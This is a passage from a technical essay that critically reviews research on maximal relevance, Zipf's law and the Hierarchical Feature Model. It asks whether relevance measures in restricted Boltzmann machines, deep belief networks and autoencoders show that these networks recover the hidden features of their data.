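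This comparison again does not come from the paper, and it is consistent with the bound on I(s,φ), which holds for both machines. It shows that relevance cannot establish the link to φ*, because relevance depends only on p(s), while the link depends on how the hidden states relate to the data. In the machine that produces static, H[φ|φ*] is as large as H[φ], but one cannot tell this from p(s).

The researchers who developed the idea intended this independence from the data. Cubero and colleagues compare relevance with entropy, which measures the amount of information regardless of what it is about. Likewise, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, set out to characterise abstract representations by their statistical properties alone, whatever they represent. The comparison with entropy is fair, but it also shows the method's limit, since the entropy of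 a message does not reveal whether the message is true. A defender could reasonably reply that the static machine is artificial, and that in a trained machine p(s) is a product of the data. But this reply relies on knowing that training succeeded, which has to be established separately.

### The principle of maximal relevance

The principle of maximal relevance holds that machines trained on richly structured data approach the largest relevance possible at their resolution, within the limits set by the architecture and the amount of data. Duranthon and colleagues call a machine that reaches this maximum an optimal learning machine. They compare machines only at equal resolution, because the relevance cannot exceed the resolution and a designer can change the resolution by adding hidden units. The relevance is zero when the machine is always in the same state and when all its states are equally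 probable, and it peaks between these extremes.

The bound makes models of high relevance natural candidates for good learners, which motivates the principle but does not prove it. Training raises the likelihood of the data, and nothing in the likelihood favors a broad range of energies. Experiments must therefore test whether trained machines come close to maximum relevance.

What the maximum looks like, on the other hand, is a matter of calculation. The task is to find the distribution p(E) with the greatest entropy for a given average energy, when energies lie between zero and some upper limit. The standard solution, by Lagrange multipliers, is p(E) ∝ e^(νE), where the constant ν depends on the chosen average. Since p(E) = W(E)e^(−E), the number of states at each energy must be

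W(E) = W₀ e^((1+ν)E)

The number of states therefore grows exponentially with energy. At ν = 0 all energies are equally probable, because the growing number of states exactly offsets the falling probability of each state.

Marsili and Roudi illustrate this with a toy model that sorts hidden states into classes of fixed sizes. At a given resolution, the noise H[s|E] is smallest when the energy of a class rises linearly with the logarithm of its size. Suppose there are four classes, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 states. At ν = 0 each class has a total probability of 1/4, so a state has a probability of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32, depending on its class. The resolution is 2.43 nats and the relevance is log 4, or 1.39 nats. A machine with eleven equally probable states has nearly the same resolution, 2.40 nats, but zero relevance.

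The constant ν also determines how relevance changes with resolution. Compressing the representation by one nat removes 1 + ν nats of noise and so changes the relevance by ν nats. Compression mostly discards noise and raises the relevance when ν is positive, but it also loses information when ν is negative. At ν = 0, the representation is as compressed as it can be without losing information in this sense. In a large sample of states from a machine with ν = 0, the number of states that occur k times falls off as 1/k². This is a form of Zipf's law, which was first noticed in word frequencies.

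Xie and Marsili explain the boundary case intuitively. A state's energy, measured in bits, is the length of its codeword, and there are 2^E binary codewords of length E. If the number of states with energy E also grows as 2^E, the machine uses short and long codewords equally fully. They later use this idea to build a machine called the Hierarchical Feature Model (HFM), in which a state's probability depends on a single number, its level of detail.

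Taking logarithms of p(E) = W(E)e^(−E) gives log W(E) = E + log p(E), so the number of states W(E) grows roughly as e^E wherever p(E) changes slowly. Exponential growth is therefore not remarkable by itself. Marsili and Roudi acknowledge that the relation also holds for ordinary physical systems, though over a narrow range of energies, so the principle is a claim about how wide that range is.

Hidden features could widen the range of energies. Duranthon and colleagues cite a result by David Schwab and colleagues, who found that a simple model acquires a broad range of energies if its parameters vary from one draw to the next. In the machine with 1,000 independent units, suppose the probability that a unit is on varies between 0.1 and 0.4 from one image to another, instead of staying at 0.2. The energy then ranges from roughly 330 to 675 nats, where before it stayed within a few dozen nats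 of 500. If the varying probability reflects a hidden feature of the data, the feature has left a trace in p(s). This is perhaps a better argument for the principle than the bound is, because it goes from the hidden features to the energies. However, it misses any feature that only determines which of two equally probable groups of states the machine enters, since such a feature, like the fair bit, leaves no trace.

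The amounts of information are also modest. In an ideal machine at ν = 0, the resolution grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, but the relevance grows only with the logarithm of that number. For 70 binary hidden units, the formulas of Duranthon and colleagues give a resolution of about 26 nats and, with energy bins one nat wide, a relevance of about 4.0 nats, close to the highest possible. Thirteen fair binary features, one for each estimated dimension of MNIST, would require 9.0 nats. Narrower bins raise the relevance, but they also require states with the same features to have more similar probabilities.

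## Measuring the bound in trained networks

Duranthon and colleagues computed the relevance exactly for RBMs with up to 24 hidden units, or about 17 million hidden states. For larger machines, they had to estimate it from a sample.

### Counting hidden states

The sample consists of N hidden states, which come either from the machine running freely or from clamping it to N images. If a state s occurs kₛ times, its estimated probability is kₛ/N. If mₖ different states occur exactly k times each, together they account for k·mₖ of the draws. Two entropies follow from these counts:

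Ĥ[s] = −Σₛ (kₛ/N) log(kₛ/N)

Ĥ[k] = −Σₖ (k·mₖ/N) log(k·mₖ/N)

Ĥ[s] is the resolution of the sample. Ĥ[k] is the sample's relevance, because states with the same count have the same estimated energy. Suppose 20 draws produce seven different states:

| Times a state occurs (k) | Number of such states (mₖ) | Draws (k·mₖ) | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

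Here Ĥ[s] is 1.61 nats and Ĥ[k] is 1.05 nats.

Duranthon and colleagues estimate the relevance of the machine, H[E], by adding the entropy of the frequencies, Ĥ[k], to the resolution, Ĥ[s], which gives H[E] ≈ Ĥ[k] + Ĥ[s]. A state with frequency f has energy E = −log f, so a small step of size df in frequency is a step of size df/f in energy. Converting the entropy of the frequencies into an entropy of energies therefore adds the average of log(1/f), which is the resolution. The sample size sets the precision because counts change only in whole steps.

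In the example the sum is 2.66 nats. The relevance in the bound never exceeds the resolution, which is 1.61 nats here, so the sum cannot be that relevance. The conversion assumes a smooth distribution with many states in every small interval of frequency, which a sample of counts does not have. The sum is still useful for comparisons. Ariel Haimovici and Matteo Marsili had calculated the largest value it can reach at each resolution for a sample of N draws, and Duranthon and colleagues examine how close a machine comes to that maximum. This comparison does not measure how many nats of information the machine contains about its features.

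The estimates of both entropies are also biased. A machine with 70 independent units, each on half the time, has a resolution of 48.5 nats, but no sample of 60,000 draws can give an Ĥ[s] above log 60,000, or 11.0. Ĥ[k] can be too high. If a machine has 20,000 equally probable states, its relevance is zero, but in 60,000 draws some states will appear once and others six times by chance, giving an Ĥ[k] of about 1.9 nats. Duranthon and colleagues call the bias immaterial for their purpose because the theoretical maximum refers to samples of the same size. Marsili and Roudi add that random error in Ĥ[k] may be much larger than the bias from estimating an entropy with few data.

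### Relevance and fit in five-spin models

If the principle of maximal relevance is right, models with higher relevance should fit structured data better. Duranthon and colleagues tested this with hidden layers of five spins, units that take the values +1 and −1. Every pair of spins is coupled with the same strength J, and each coupling is either positive, favouring agreement, or negative, favouring disagreement. The ten pairs allow 1,024 patterns of signs, which fall into seven classes when patterns with the same number of states at each energy level are grouped together. Class A, which includes the model with one negative coupling and nine positive ones, has the highest relevance over a wide range of resolutions. The area under its curve of relevance against resolution is 4.77, compared with 4.18 when all couplings are positive and 0.31 when all are negative.

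They fitted every class to two datasets of nine binary variables. One recorded how the nine justices of the US Supreme Court voted in 895 cases, and the other contained a 3 × 3 patch of merged pixels from the 60,000 MNIST digits. For each value of J, they adjusted the biases and the weights between the spins and the data to maximise the likelihood. On both datasets, class A had the highest likelihood over a wide range of resolutions that included the best overall fit.

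All the classes have the same number of adjustable parameters, so parameter count does not explain class A's better fit. But class A also has the highest stochastic complexity, which measures roughly how many distinguishable distributions a model can produce as J varies. Its better fit may therefore come from this flexibility, with high relevance as a by-product. The experiment also does not test recovery, since nobody knows the hidden features of the justices' votes.

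### Restricted Boltzmann machines during training

Duranthon and colleagues next trained RBMs with 15 to 70 hidden units on their reduced MNIST images, for 300 passes through the data. At every size, the sum Ĥ[k] + Ĥ[s] quickly came close to the theoretical maximum for the RBM's resolution. As training continued, the resolution fell, which means the representations became further compressed.

Closeness to the theoretical curve is stronger evidence of learning when the resolution Ĥ[s] is low enough for a machine's states to recur often. When every draw gives a different state, Ĥ[s] is log N and Ĥ[k] must be zero, so the machine lies on the curve whatever it has learned.

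The exact calculations avoid the problems of sampling. For an RBM with 22 hidden units, Duranthon and colleagues computed the energies of all 4.2 million hidden states at seven points from the first training pass to the last. The energy spectrum broadened steadily, as the principle predicts. The energies of the states assigned to the training images also broadened and ended with a similar distribution, which suggests that the breadth does not come only from states never assigned to real digits.

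They also followed an RBM with 24 units, measuring energy in bins of half a nat. Its path was less regular, alternating between phases of compression, in which the resolution fell, and phases of expansion, in which the machine moved back towards the ideal curve. In the 22-unit machine, the number of states grew roughly exponentially with energy after one and ten passes, when the system was closest to the ideal, but departed from this pattern later. So the distance from maximum relevance does not seem to be a good measure of how far training has progressed. These runs used batches of 1,000 images because the usual batches of about ten, though better for learning, made the paths very noisy.

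Broadening is also easy to produce. An RBM that starts with weights and biases near zero has almost the same energy in every state, so nearly any change will spread the energies out. If training only lowered the probability that each of 22 independent units is on from 0.5 to 0.2, the standard deviation of the energy would rise from zero to 2.6 nats, even though no unit would respond to anything in an image. Controls are therefore needed to test whether the broadening depends on the data.

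### Gaussian machines and shuffled digits

Training does not broaden the spectrum of the Gaussian learning machine described in the previous section. The energy of a state is a constant plus half the sum of n squared standard normal variables, where n is the number of hidden units, so its variance is n/2 whatever the weights are. With 70 units, the standard deviation is 5.9 nats before and after training.

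This is a weak control because its result is mathematically guaranteed. It also compares two kinds of machine, whereas testing if structure in the data causes the broadening requires comparing the same machine on structured and unstructured data. Song and colleagues had made this comparison with their ten-layer deep belief network. They trained one copy on MNIST and another on digits whose pixels they had shuffled at random, and also measured the network before training. They also grouped the images by k-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, here between 4 and 16,384.

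| Representation | Resolution | Relevance at intermediate resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MNIST | Spread over the whole range | Close to the maximum down to the sixth layer |
| Trained on shuffled MNIST | Mostly very high or very low | Far below the maximum |
| Untrained | Mostly very high or very low | High |
| k-means clusters of MNIST | Set by the number of clusters | Well below the trained network's |

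The result for shuffled digits supports the principle, since the same network, trained the same way, reached high relevance only when the data had structure. The k-means result suggests that high relevance does not come from the digits alone, since any method of grouping them would then reproduce it.

In the untrained network, the few layers that fell between the extremes of resolution had high relevance even though their weights were random. Song and colleagues conclude that learning mainly spreads the layers over the range of resolutions. If so, high relevance in a single layer is poor evidence that the layer has learned anything, let alone that it has recovered the hidden features.

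They also asked which layer generates the best digits. They started from 60,000 random states of each layer, ran 10,000 rounds of sampling, and passed the results down to the pixels. A separate classifier, with an error rate of 1.6%, then labelled the generated images. The sixth layer, with 25 units, came closest to the proportions of the ten digits in MNIST. It also had the largest sum Ĥ[s] + Ĥ[k]. Shallow layers produced varied but sometimes odd digits, while the last layer produced stereotyped ones. The pattern held for other deep, narrowing networks and for images of handwritten letters. But this comparison measures only how often each digit appears, not how well it is drawn, so a layer that drew malformed digits in the right proportions would still do well.

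### Zipf's law and hidden variables

The states of the sixth layer roughly followed Zipf's law, with mₖ proportional to 1/k². All the trained layers followed power laws, with exponents that decreased with depth. Marsili and Roudi call such power laws statistical criticality. The name comes from physics, where a critical point marks a transition between two phases, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. Fluctuations are unusually large at a critical point.

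Mora and Bialek (2010), in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, argued that Zipf's law is a signature of criticality. Under Zipf's law, the logarithm of the number of states rises linearly with energy. In statistical physics, this linear relationship means an infinite specific heat, which is a mark of a critical point. Zipf's law appears in word frequencies, neural activity and zebrafish antibodies, so some researchers have suspected that living systems tune themselves to critical points.

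In *On sampling and modeling complex systems*, Marsili, Mastromatteo and Roudi (2013) gave a different explanation of Zipf's law, which led to the principle of maximal relevance. They argue that the law arises when the variables used to describe a system reveal a wide range of variation. Marsili and Roudi later illustrated this with city populations, which follow a power law, and postal code populations, which do not. They infer that city is more informative than postal code about where people decide to live.

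Duranthon and colleagues found that a critical point raises relevance, but that relevance can be high without one. In a large system of n spins with equal positive couplings, relevance grows as ½ log n away from the critical point and as fast as ¾ log n at it. A nested arrangement of positive and negative couplings reached about 1.57 log n without tuning to a critical point.

In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013), Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta offered a simpler explanation by showing that Zipf's law appears whenever a large system depends on an unobserved variable that fluctuates enough. For example, suppose 100 units are each independently on with probability q, and q varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from one draw to the next. Every number of active units from 0 to 100 then has the same probability, 1/101. All the states with, say, 30 active units share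 this probability equally, so the probability of each is inversely proportional to how many there are, which is the condition for Zipf's law. The relevance is about 3.9 nats, compared with 2.8 if q stays at 0.2.

Schwab and colleagues derived the result for a broad class of models as the number of units grows, and checked it in finite systems. With 100 independent units, Zipf's law held almost perfectly as they varied the spread of the hidden variable by a factor of 100. It failed when the spread was too small to affect the units much. The law also held approximately when the units interacted. In simulations of 200 spins with random couplings, the slope of log probability against log rank was −1.011, compared with the predicted −1.

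Recordings of a blowfly neuron that responds to motion also followed Zipf's law when divided into sequences of 40 one-millisecond steps. A simulated neuron followed it too, although it fired at random, at a rate set by the same moving stimulus, with a short pause after each spike. So the real neuron's activity did not require special tuning to follow Zipf's law, only a varying stimulus.

*Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) strengthens the case against criticality. In a standard model whose units all interact through one shared quantity, fluctuations at the critical point were too small to produce an observable Zipf's law, though the rarest states might still follow one.

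Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, extended the explanation to data that need not have many dimensions. Even if the energies fall in a narrow range for each value of the hidden variable, mixing the ranges gives a broad distribution when the centre of the range moves as the variable changes. They measured this effect by the share of the variance in energy that comes from shifts in the average energy, which is 0.58 for English words when the hidden variable is part of speech. Conjunctions are few and common, while nouns are many and rare, so the whole vocabulary follows Zipf's law even though nouns alone do not.

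Duranthon and colleagues accept the mechanism and say that the hidden features of the data act as the hidden variable. But this makes a broad spectrum weaker evidence than their principle might suggest. In the example with 100 units, the energies would be the same whether q stood for the slant of a digit, the thickness of the pen or the brightness of the scanner. A broad spectrum suggests that something hidden varies, but we can't tell from it what that is or whether the machine represents it separately from everything else. There may not even be a hidden variable, since Aitchison and colleagues describe their mechanism as one of many that can produce Zipf's law.

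They also stress that a hidden variable broadens the spectrum only if the average energy depends on it, which is why the fair bit in the previous section did not broaden it. The results for shuffled digits fit this account and the principle of maximal relevance equally well, because shuffling destroys most of the systematic differences between digits.

One could get more specific evidence by applying their measure to a trained RBM, using a known property of the images, such as slant, as the hidden variable. If slant accounted for much of the variance in energy, the hidden states would have to carry information about slant. A low share of the variance would be inconclusive, because the RBM might represent different slants with states of equal energy.

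### Relevance tested against known answers

In cluster analysis, each cluster label acts as a hidden state, and researchers can check the clusters against an independently known classification. Marsili and Roudi report that, of two algorithms applied to measurements of 150 iris flowers, the one with higher relevance came closer to the three true species. But Sikdar and colleagues compared many algorithms on many datasets and found that resolution predicted the best algorithm and relevance did not. Marsili and Roudi reply that these comparisons used few clusters, and that relevance then usually nearly equals resolution. When they divided 4,000 stocks into many clusters, the sum Ĥ[s] + Ĥ[k] was the better predictor.

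Mele, Campos Moreno and Potestio (2026), in *The bliss of dimensionality*, tested whether relevance can be used to choose the number of clusters. They generated data from known distributions and found the number of clusters whose frequencies best matched the true probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They compared this number with the one that maximizes relevance and the one that maximizes the sum Ĥ[s] + Ĥ[k], which corresponds to Zipf's law. Both of these can be found without knowing the true distribution.

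In one dimension, both criteria gave too many clusters. In two or more dimensions, the best number lay between the numbers they gave, and in high dimensions the largest sum came close to it. Mele and colleagues found the same for artificial digits drawn from normal distributions fitted to MNIST, where maximum relevance gave too few clusters, by a factor of up to four. They left out the digit 1 because its relevance was anomalous. These results favour balancing resolution and relevance over maximising relevance, but even with the right number of clusters, the boundaries between them may not follow any hidden feature.

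Their last test comes closer to recovery. Alanine dipeptide is a small molecule whose shape depends mainly on two angles. Mele and colleagues clustered simulated molecules by the positions of all their atoms, without using the angles, and then compared the clusters with the angles. In all ten simulations, the best number of clusters again lay between the numbers given by the two criteria, though neither matched it consistently. In the simulation they show in detail, the clusters reproduced the main features of the distribution of the angles. This is probably largely because the clustering groups molecules of similar shape, which tends to preserve the angles at any reasonable number of clusters.

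## The Hierarchical Feature Model and representations independent of the data

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained a machine and then checked whether its internal representation p(s) had approached maximum relevance. Xie and Marsili instead choose a p(s) of maximal relevance before training and hold it fixed, so that training can change only p(x|s). They call this distribution the Hierarchical Feature Model (HFM). Its hidden units have a definite order, which makes it easier to check what a trained machine has recovered.

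### Learning only how states produce data

In this kind of machine, hidden unit sᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Given the hidden state, the machine draws its pixels exactly as an RBM does. But its p(s) does not depend on the weights, whereas changing an RBM's weights also changes its p(s).

The weights from unit i to all the pixels form a vector wᵢ, which Xie and Marsili call feature i. Displayed as an image, it shows which pixels become more likely to be black when the unit turns on. For example, a pixel with a bias of zero is black half the time, and a feature with a weight of log 4 on that pixel raises the probability to 0.8.

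Variational autoencoders also fix p(s) in advance, usually as independent normal variables, largely because these are easy to compute with. Xie and Marsili wanted a distribution that follows from general principles. They compare training their machine to organising data in an archive whose layout already exists, and regard this as a form of understanding.

### Deriving the Hierarchical Feature Model

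The derivation assumes that the features are ordered from the coarsest, s₁, to the most detailed, sₙ. The level of detail m(s) is the index of the most detailed feature present, or 0 if there are none. The states 010 and 110 therefore both have level 2.

Xie and Marsili first require maximal ignorance about how features combine. If feature k is present, each coarser feature must be present with probability one half, independently of the others. All states with the same level of detail, m(s), then have the same probability, so p(s) can depend only on m(s). There is one state at level 0 and there are 2^(k−1) states at level k, because each of the k − 1 coarser features can be present or absent.

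They also require maximal relevance, which means that the number of states must grow exponentially with energy. The number of states doubles with each level, so the two requirements are compatible only if each level adds the same amount of energy, g. The probability of a state is then

h(s) = (1/Z) exp(−g·m(s))

This is the form that Orientale Caputo and colleagues use in the 2026 version of *Absolute abstraction*. They point out that it is also the distribution with the greatest entropy for a given average level of detail. With three features and g = log 2, each step up in level halves the probability of a state:

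| Level of detail m | States s₁s₂s₃ | Probability of each state | Probability of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 010, 110 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 001, 101, 011, 111 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The relevance is 1.33 nats and the resolution is 1.75 nats.

The 2023 version of Xie and Marsili's paper uses a slightly different energy, g·max(m − 1, 0), which makes 000 and 100 equally probable. In the example, each of the four levels then has a probability of 0.25, and the first feature is present half the time, independently of the others.

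The constant g controls how many features the model uses. With 100 features, the average level of detail is about 95 at g = 0.5, about 50 at g = log 2 (0.69), and about 2 at g = 1. This change, which physicists would call a phase transition, becomes more abrupt as the number of features grows. At g = log 2, the states follow Zipf's law.

In the HFM, the presence of a detailed feature leaves every coarser one completely uncertain, whereas in a taxonomy detailed features imply coarse ones, so an animal with antlers must be a mammal. The HFM's assumption is strong, and it comes from the principle of ignorance, not from data. In *Statistical signatures of abstraction in deep neural networks*, an earlier version of *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo and Marsili (2024) acknowledge that the 2023 experiments do not show the HFM to be better than any other model, and they argue for it on theoretical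 grounds.

### Four planted features

Xie and Marsili tested recovery on artificial images of 12 × 12 pixels whose features they had chosen. Each of the four features raised the probability that a pixel was black from 0.5 to 0.8 in one region. The regions were the central 6 × 6 square, the upper and lower halves of a band around it, and the outermost ring of pixels. Xie and Marsili drew 6,000 hidden states from the HFM with g = 0.7, close to log 2, and generated one image from each.

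The machine learned its features one at a time. Each new feature began with zero weights, and the algorithm assigned it to the images that the machine described worst. The algorithm then alternated between fitting the weights with the hidden states fixed and moving each image to the hidden state with the highest joint probability p(x,s), until no image changed state. This procedure used the clamped state of each image, not an average over states.

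The joint likelihood of the images and their states rose sharply until the machine had four features and fell when it had more. The first four learned features matched the planted ones, while the later ones looked like noise and grew steadily weaker. The likelihood can fall because each extra feature creates new states, which take probability from the existing ones. At g = log 2, going from four features to five lowers the probability of every existing state by a sixth, and a feature that describes only noise does not make up for the loss.

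Unlike the experiments on relevance, this one compares what a machine learned with a known answer, and the two matched. But the conditions were very favourable. The data came from the same class of models that Xie and Marsili then fitted, with the same p(s) and the same rule for drawing pixels. The regions did not overlap, so each pixel depended on a single feature, and an ideal observer could correctly tell, about 97% of the time, whether a given feature was present in an image. The features also differed in frequency, which helps a model with a fixed order to tell them apart. In an HFM of this size, the first is present in about 50% of images and the others in about 40%, 30% and 20%. It remains unclear what the machine would learn if the features overlapped or combined in ways the HFM does not assume.

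A personality questionnaire provided a more realistic test. It has 50 questions, ten for each of five traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, and about a million people had completed it. Xie and Marsili trained a separate machine for each of eight countries. The likelihood peaked at six or seven features. In six countries, each of the first five features had its largest weights on the ten questions for one trait, but the match was not clear in India and Mexico. The result is encouraging because the data did not come from an HFM. However, the ten questions for a trait are meant to measure the same thing, so answers to them should be correlated, and simpler methods would probably find the same groups.

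### Stability as the machine grows

With handwritten digits, one can at least check whether a machine keeps learning the same features. Xie and Marsili trained machines with up to 31 features on their reduced MNIST images. They measured how far each weight vector moved as they added features, using one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors. The coarse features of the HFM hardly changed when they added more detailed ones. In an RBM trained on the same images, each new unit changed the features it had already learned. The coarse features of the HFM also settled with fewer training images than the detailed ones did.

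When g was below log 2, adding features made the machine fit new images worse, and the distribution of states it assigned to the images differed greatly from p(s). Above log 2, the fit to new images levelled off as features were added, and the two distributions stayed close. Xie and Marsili conclude that values of g near log 2 work best.

Stability helps anyone trying to interpret a model, since a feature that changes whenever the machine gains a unit is unlikely to describe the data. But some of the stability comes from the training method, in which each new feature builds on the ones already learned. When Xie and Marsili trained 100 features at once on larger images, several were near copies of one another. The features also differed substantially from those of a second machine, which had learned 50 features first and the other 50 later. Both machines had the same p(s) and the same data,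 so fixing p(s) was not enough to determine the features, at least with these algorithms.

### Why broader data might lead to the same representation

Orientale Caputo and colleagues go further and propose that ordinary networks approach the HFM without anyone imposing it, provided that their layers are deep and their training data broad. Their argument borrows from the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to study a system at larger and larger scales. They repeatedly blur out the smallest details and then rescale the system to its original size. A fixed point is a distribution that this procedure leaves unchanged.

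They give the example of a representation of the animals on one continent that has to expand when explorers discover another. The number of hidden units and the resolution stay the same, so the representation must give up some detail. The transformation has three steps:

1. Add a new coarsest feature, which is present half the time and independent of all the others.
2. Move a share α of the total probability to the featureless state, choosing α so that the resolution ends up where it started.
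3. Drop the most detailed feature.

In each round, a hidden state either resets to 000…0, with probability α, or gains a coin flip at the front while its other features move one place back. If the last reset was two rounds ago, the first two features are coin flips and the rest are absent. For any given number of rounds since the last reset, every pattern of the coin flips is equally likely. After many rounds, the probability of a state therefore depends only on its level of detail, as in the HFM.

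The fixed point is the distribution of the first n features of an HFM with infinitely many, which is not exactly the HFM with n features. For three features and g = log 4, the featureless state has a probability of 0.67 at the fixed point and 0.70 in the HFM. The fixed point exists only for g above log 2, where α = 1 − 2exp(−g). As g falls towards log 2, α goes to zero and all states become equally probable. Orientale Caputo and colleagues also define a reverse transformation, for zooming in on part of the data, whose fixed point is the HFM itself.

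The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends closely on the choice of steps. Assuming that a new feature is a fair coin, independent of the rest, is much the same as assuming the HFM's maximal ignorance. The second step makes the featureless state common, and without it all states would end up equally probable. Real data may not behave this way. If someone adds pictures of clothes to a set of handwritten digits, a new feature that separates clothes from digits could be close to a fair coin. But it would hardly be independent of the old features, since features that describe pen strokes would be rarer among the clothes. Training also doesn't carry out the three steps explicitly.

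### Tests in deep belief networks

The first evidence came from the ten-layer deep belief network that Song and colleagues had used. Orientale Caputo and Marsili trained it on handwritten digits, handwritten letters and pictures of clothes. In all three cases, the representations were closer to the HFM in deeper layers. Shallow layers were closer to pairwise models, in which units interact only two at a time, whereas the HFM involves interactions among larger groups. A network trained on digits and letters together came noticeably closer to the HFM than networks trained on either alone, but only in its deepest layers.

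Comparing a layer with the HFM requires matching each hidden unit to a feature and deciding whether the unit's "on" or "off" state means the feature is present. Orientale Caputo and colleagues decide which state means "present" by treating the layer's most common state as the one with no features. They match units to features by swapping pairs of units as long as a swap improves the fit. They then report the layer's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best-fitting HFM, divided by the number of units.

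The search gives the HFM a considerable advantage. Twelve units have about 479 million possible orders, and choosing a good one will make almost any distribution look more like the HFM. A useful control would be to run the same search on networks trained on shuffled images, as Song and colleagues did for relevance.

In the 2026 experiments, Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained the network on progressively broader data. They began with shifted and rotated copies of the digit 2, then added the other digits, pictures of clothes, three batches of letters and finally CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 photographs of objects and animals. They drew 100,000 hidden states from each of layers five to nine, which have between 10 and 30 units. They could not reliably estimate the distributions of shallower layers, which casts some doubt on the 2024 version's results for those layers.

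The divergence generally fell as depth and breadth increased together. At a fixed depth, however, the representation first approached the HFM as the data broadened and then moved away from it. Orientale Caputo and colleagues infer that abstraction requires both depth and breadth. This inference fits their theory, which concerns the limit in which both are infinite. It also makes the theory hard to refute with small networks, because one can always blame a divergence on too little depth.

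The order of the datasets also affected the results, and the approach was smoother when each new dataset resembled the earlier ones. Each network started from the weights learned on the narrower data and then trained for up to 100,000 more passes, so the networks with the broadest data had also trained the longest. Some of the apparent effect of breadth may therefore be due to training time.

In one series, some representations collapsed when Orientale Caputo and colleagues added CIFAR-10. Some also collapsed when they extended training to a million passes, after which the layers were nearly always in one or two states. A layer that is always in the same state cannot distinguish any two images, yet an HFM with a very large g fits it perfectly. At the other extreme, an HFM with g = 0 perfectly fits a layer whose units are independent fair coins, such as the hidden layer of an RBM with all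 weights and biases set to zero. A small divergence is therefore evidence of an abstract representation only if g lies well between these extremes.

### Tests in autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained autoencoders with twelve units in the middle layer and between one and seven hidden layers on either side. They treated the twelve values for each image as probabilities and drew ten binary states from them. For each dataset and depth, they averaged results over six networks. They trained every network from scratch, so the networks given broader datasets did not start with more training than the others.

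The divergence from the fixed point fell with depth and, at every depth, as the data broadened from the digit 2 to letters and clothes. In networks with six hidden layers trained on the broadest data, the ten most common states were also the ten most probable states of the fixed point. These results are cleaner than those for deep belief networks because they show no collapse and no reversal of the trend.

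But the fitted value of g also approached log 2 as depth and breadth increased, and at log 2 the fixed point is a uniform distribution, equivalent to random coin flips. The middle layers may therefore have been moving partly towards randomness. When Orientale Caputo and colleagues fitted the ordinary HFM to the networks with four or more hidden layers, they found values of g between 0.15 and 0.5. An HFM with twelve features and g in this range has an entropy of about 10.7 to 12 bits, compared with exactly 12 bits for twelve fair coin flips.

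They reply that the representation is still very different from a uniform one, citing the match among the ten most common states. This is reasonable, because fair coins would produce every state equally often. The match suggests that the HFM describes the most common states well, although they make up only a small part of the distribution when g is that low.

### Where the information about the data goes

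If p(s) does become the same for all data, whatever is specific to a dataset must lie in p(x|s), as Orientale Caputo and colleagues conclude. Similarly, an ideal compression program turns any text into what looks like a random string of bits. Nobody can learn what the text was about from the statistics of the string without also having the program that turns the bits back into text.

Xie and Marsili trained one HFM on handwritten digits and another on the personality questionnaire, with the same p(s). They then used the hidden states that the first machine assigned to pictures of the digit 7 to generate answers from the second. These answers showed more neuroticism than average, while those generated from pictures of the digit 1 showed less. Xie and Marsili offer this as an example of how a machine might associate unrelated subjects. It also shows that a hidden state with the same probability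 in both machines can represent a 7 in one and an anxious person in the other.

p(s) therefore determines neither the features nor how much a machine has learned. Before training, all of an HFM's weights are zero and its hidden state carries no information about the images. Its relevance is still the same as after training, 1.33 nats in the example with three features. The RBM that produced only static was a contrived case, but every machine with a fixed p(s) starts out this way.

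In an ordinary RBM, p(s) does contain information about the data. Xie and Marsili trained an RBM with 100 hidden units on digits, showed it handwritten letters and found the most likely hidden state for each. The RBM redrew the letters reasonably well from these states, even though the states were typically about 10⁵² times less probable than those of digits. It could therefore draw both letters and digits with the same weights, and p(s) made it a model of digits by giving their states much higher probability.

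Deep layers may lie between these two cases. When Orientale Caputo and Marsili trained a deep belief network on one dataset and then on another, the weights of the deep layers changed more than those of the shallow layers. One would expect this if information about the data moves into the weights as p(s) becomes more universal.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues also see support in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that networks trained on different data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. But sharing p(s) is a much weaker kind of agreement, because two networks can have identical distributions of hidden states and still assign the same photograph to unrelated states.

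### Two meanings of "feature"

Duranthon and colleagues require the extracted features φ(s) to be a sufficient statistic for p(s). In the HFM, the level of detail m(s), a single number, is sufficient. Its entropy equals the relevance, so the lower bound on the information about the extracted features holds with equality.

But states at the same level of detail can have different features. Suppose the three features in the table were a slant, a loop and a crossbar, in that order. A digit at level 3 would have a crossbar, but it might or might not have a slant or a loop. The four states at that level would produce four different kinds of image.

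In the test with planted features, the hidden states had an entropy of 2.44 nats and a relevance of 1.33 nats. The other 1.11 nats specify which of the coarser features were present. Marsili and Roudi would class these as noise, but the images could not be drawn correctly without them. A representation that recovered only the sufficient statistic would therefore have lost almost half of the information about the planted features.

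The word "feature" has two meanings in this work. Duranthon and colleagues use it for a function of the hidden state that is sufficient for p(s). Orientale Caputo and Marsili do the same when they loosely define hidden features as approximate sufficient statistics. Xie and Marsili use it for a hidden unit together with its weight vector, which belongs to p(x|s).

Evidence about one kind of feature is not evidence about the other. When a deep layer approaches the HFM, its probabilities come to depend mainly on the level of detail, but its weight vectors could still be almost anything. The planted features were weight vectors, and the machine could recover them only because p(x|s) was free to change. The claim that a model recovers the hidden features of its data requires a φ that distinguishes the individual units, and a universal p(s) does not help find one.

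## When the data determine the hidden features

A feature is identifiable if the data distribution determines it, up to a stated set of transformations. This definition assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data. If two sets of features give every image the same probability, more data cannot distinguish them, and a machine can find the set that produced the data only by luck or with help from something other than the fit.

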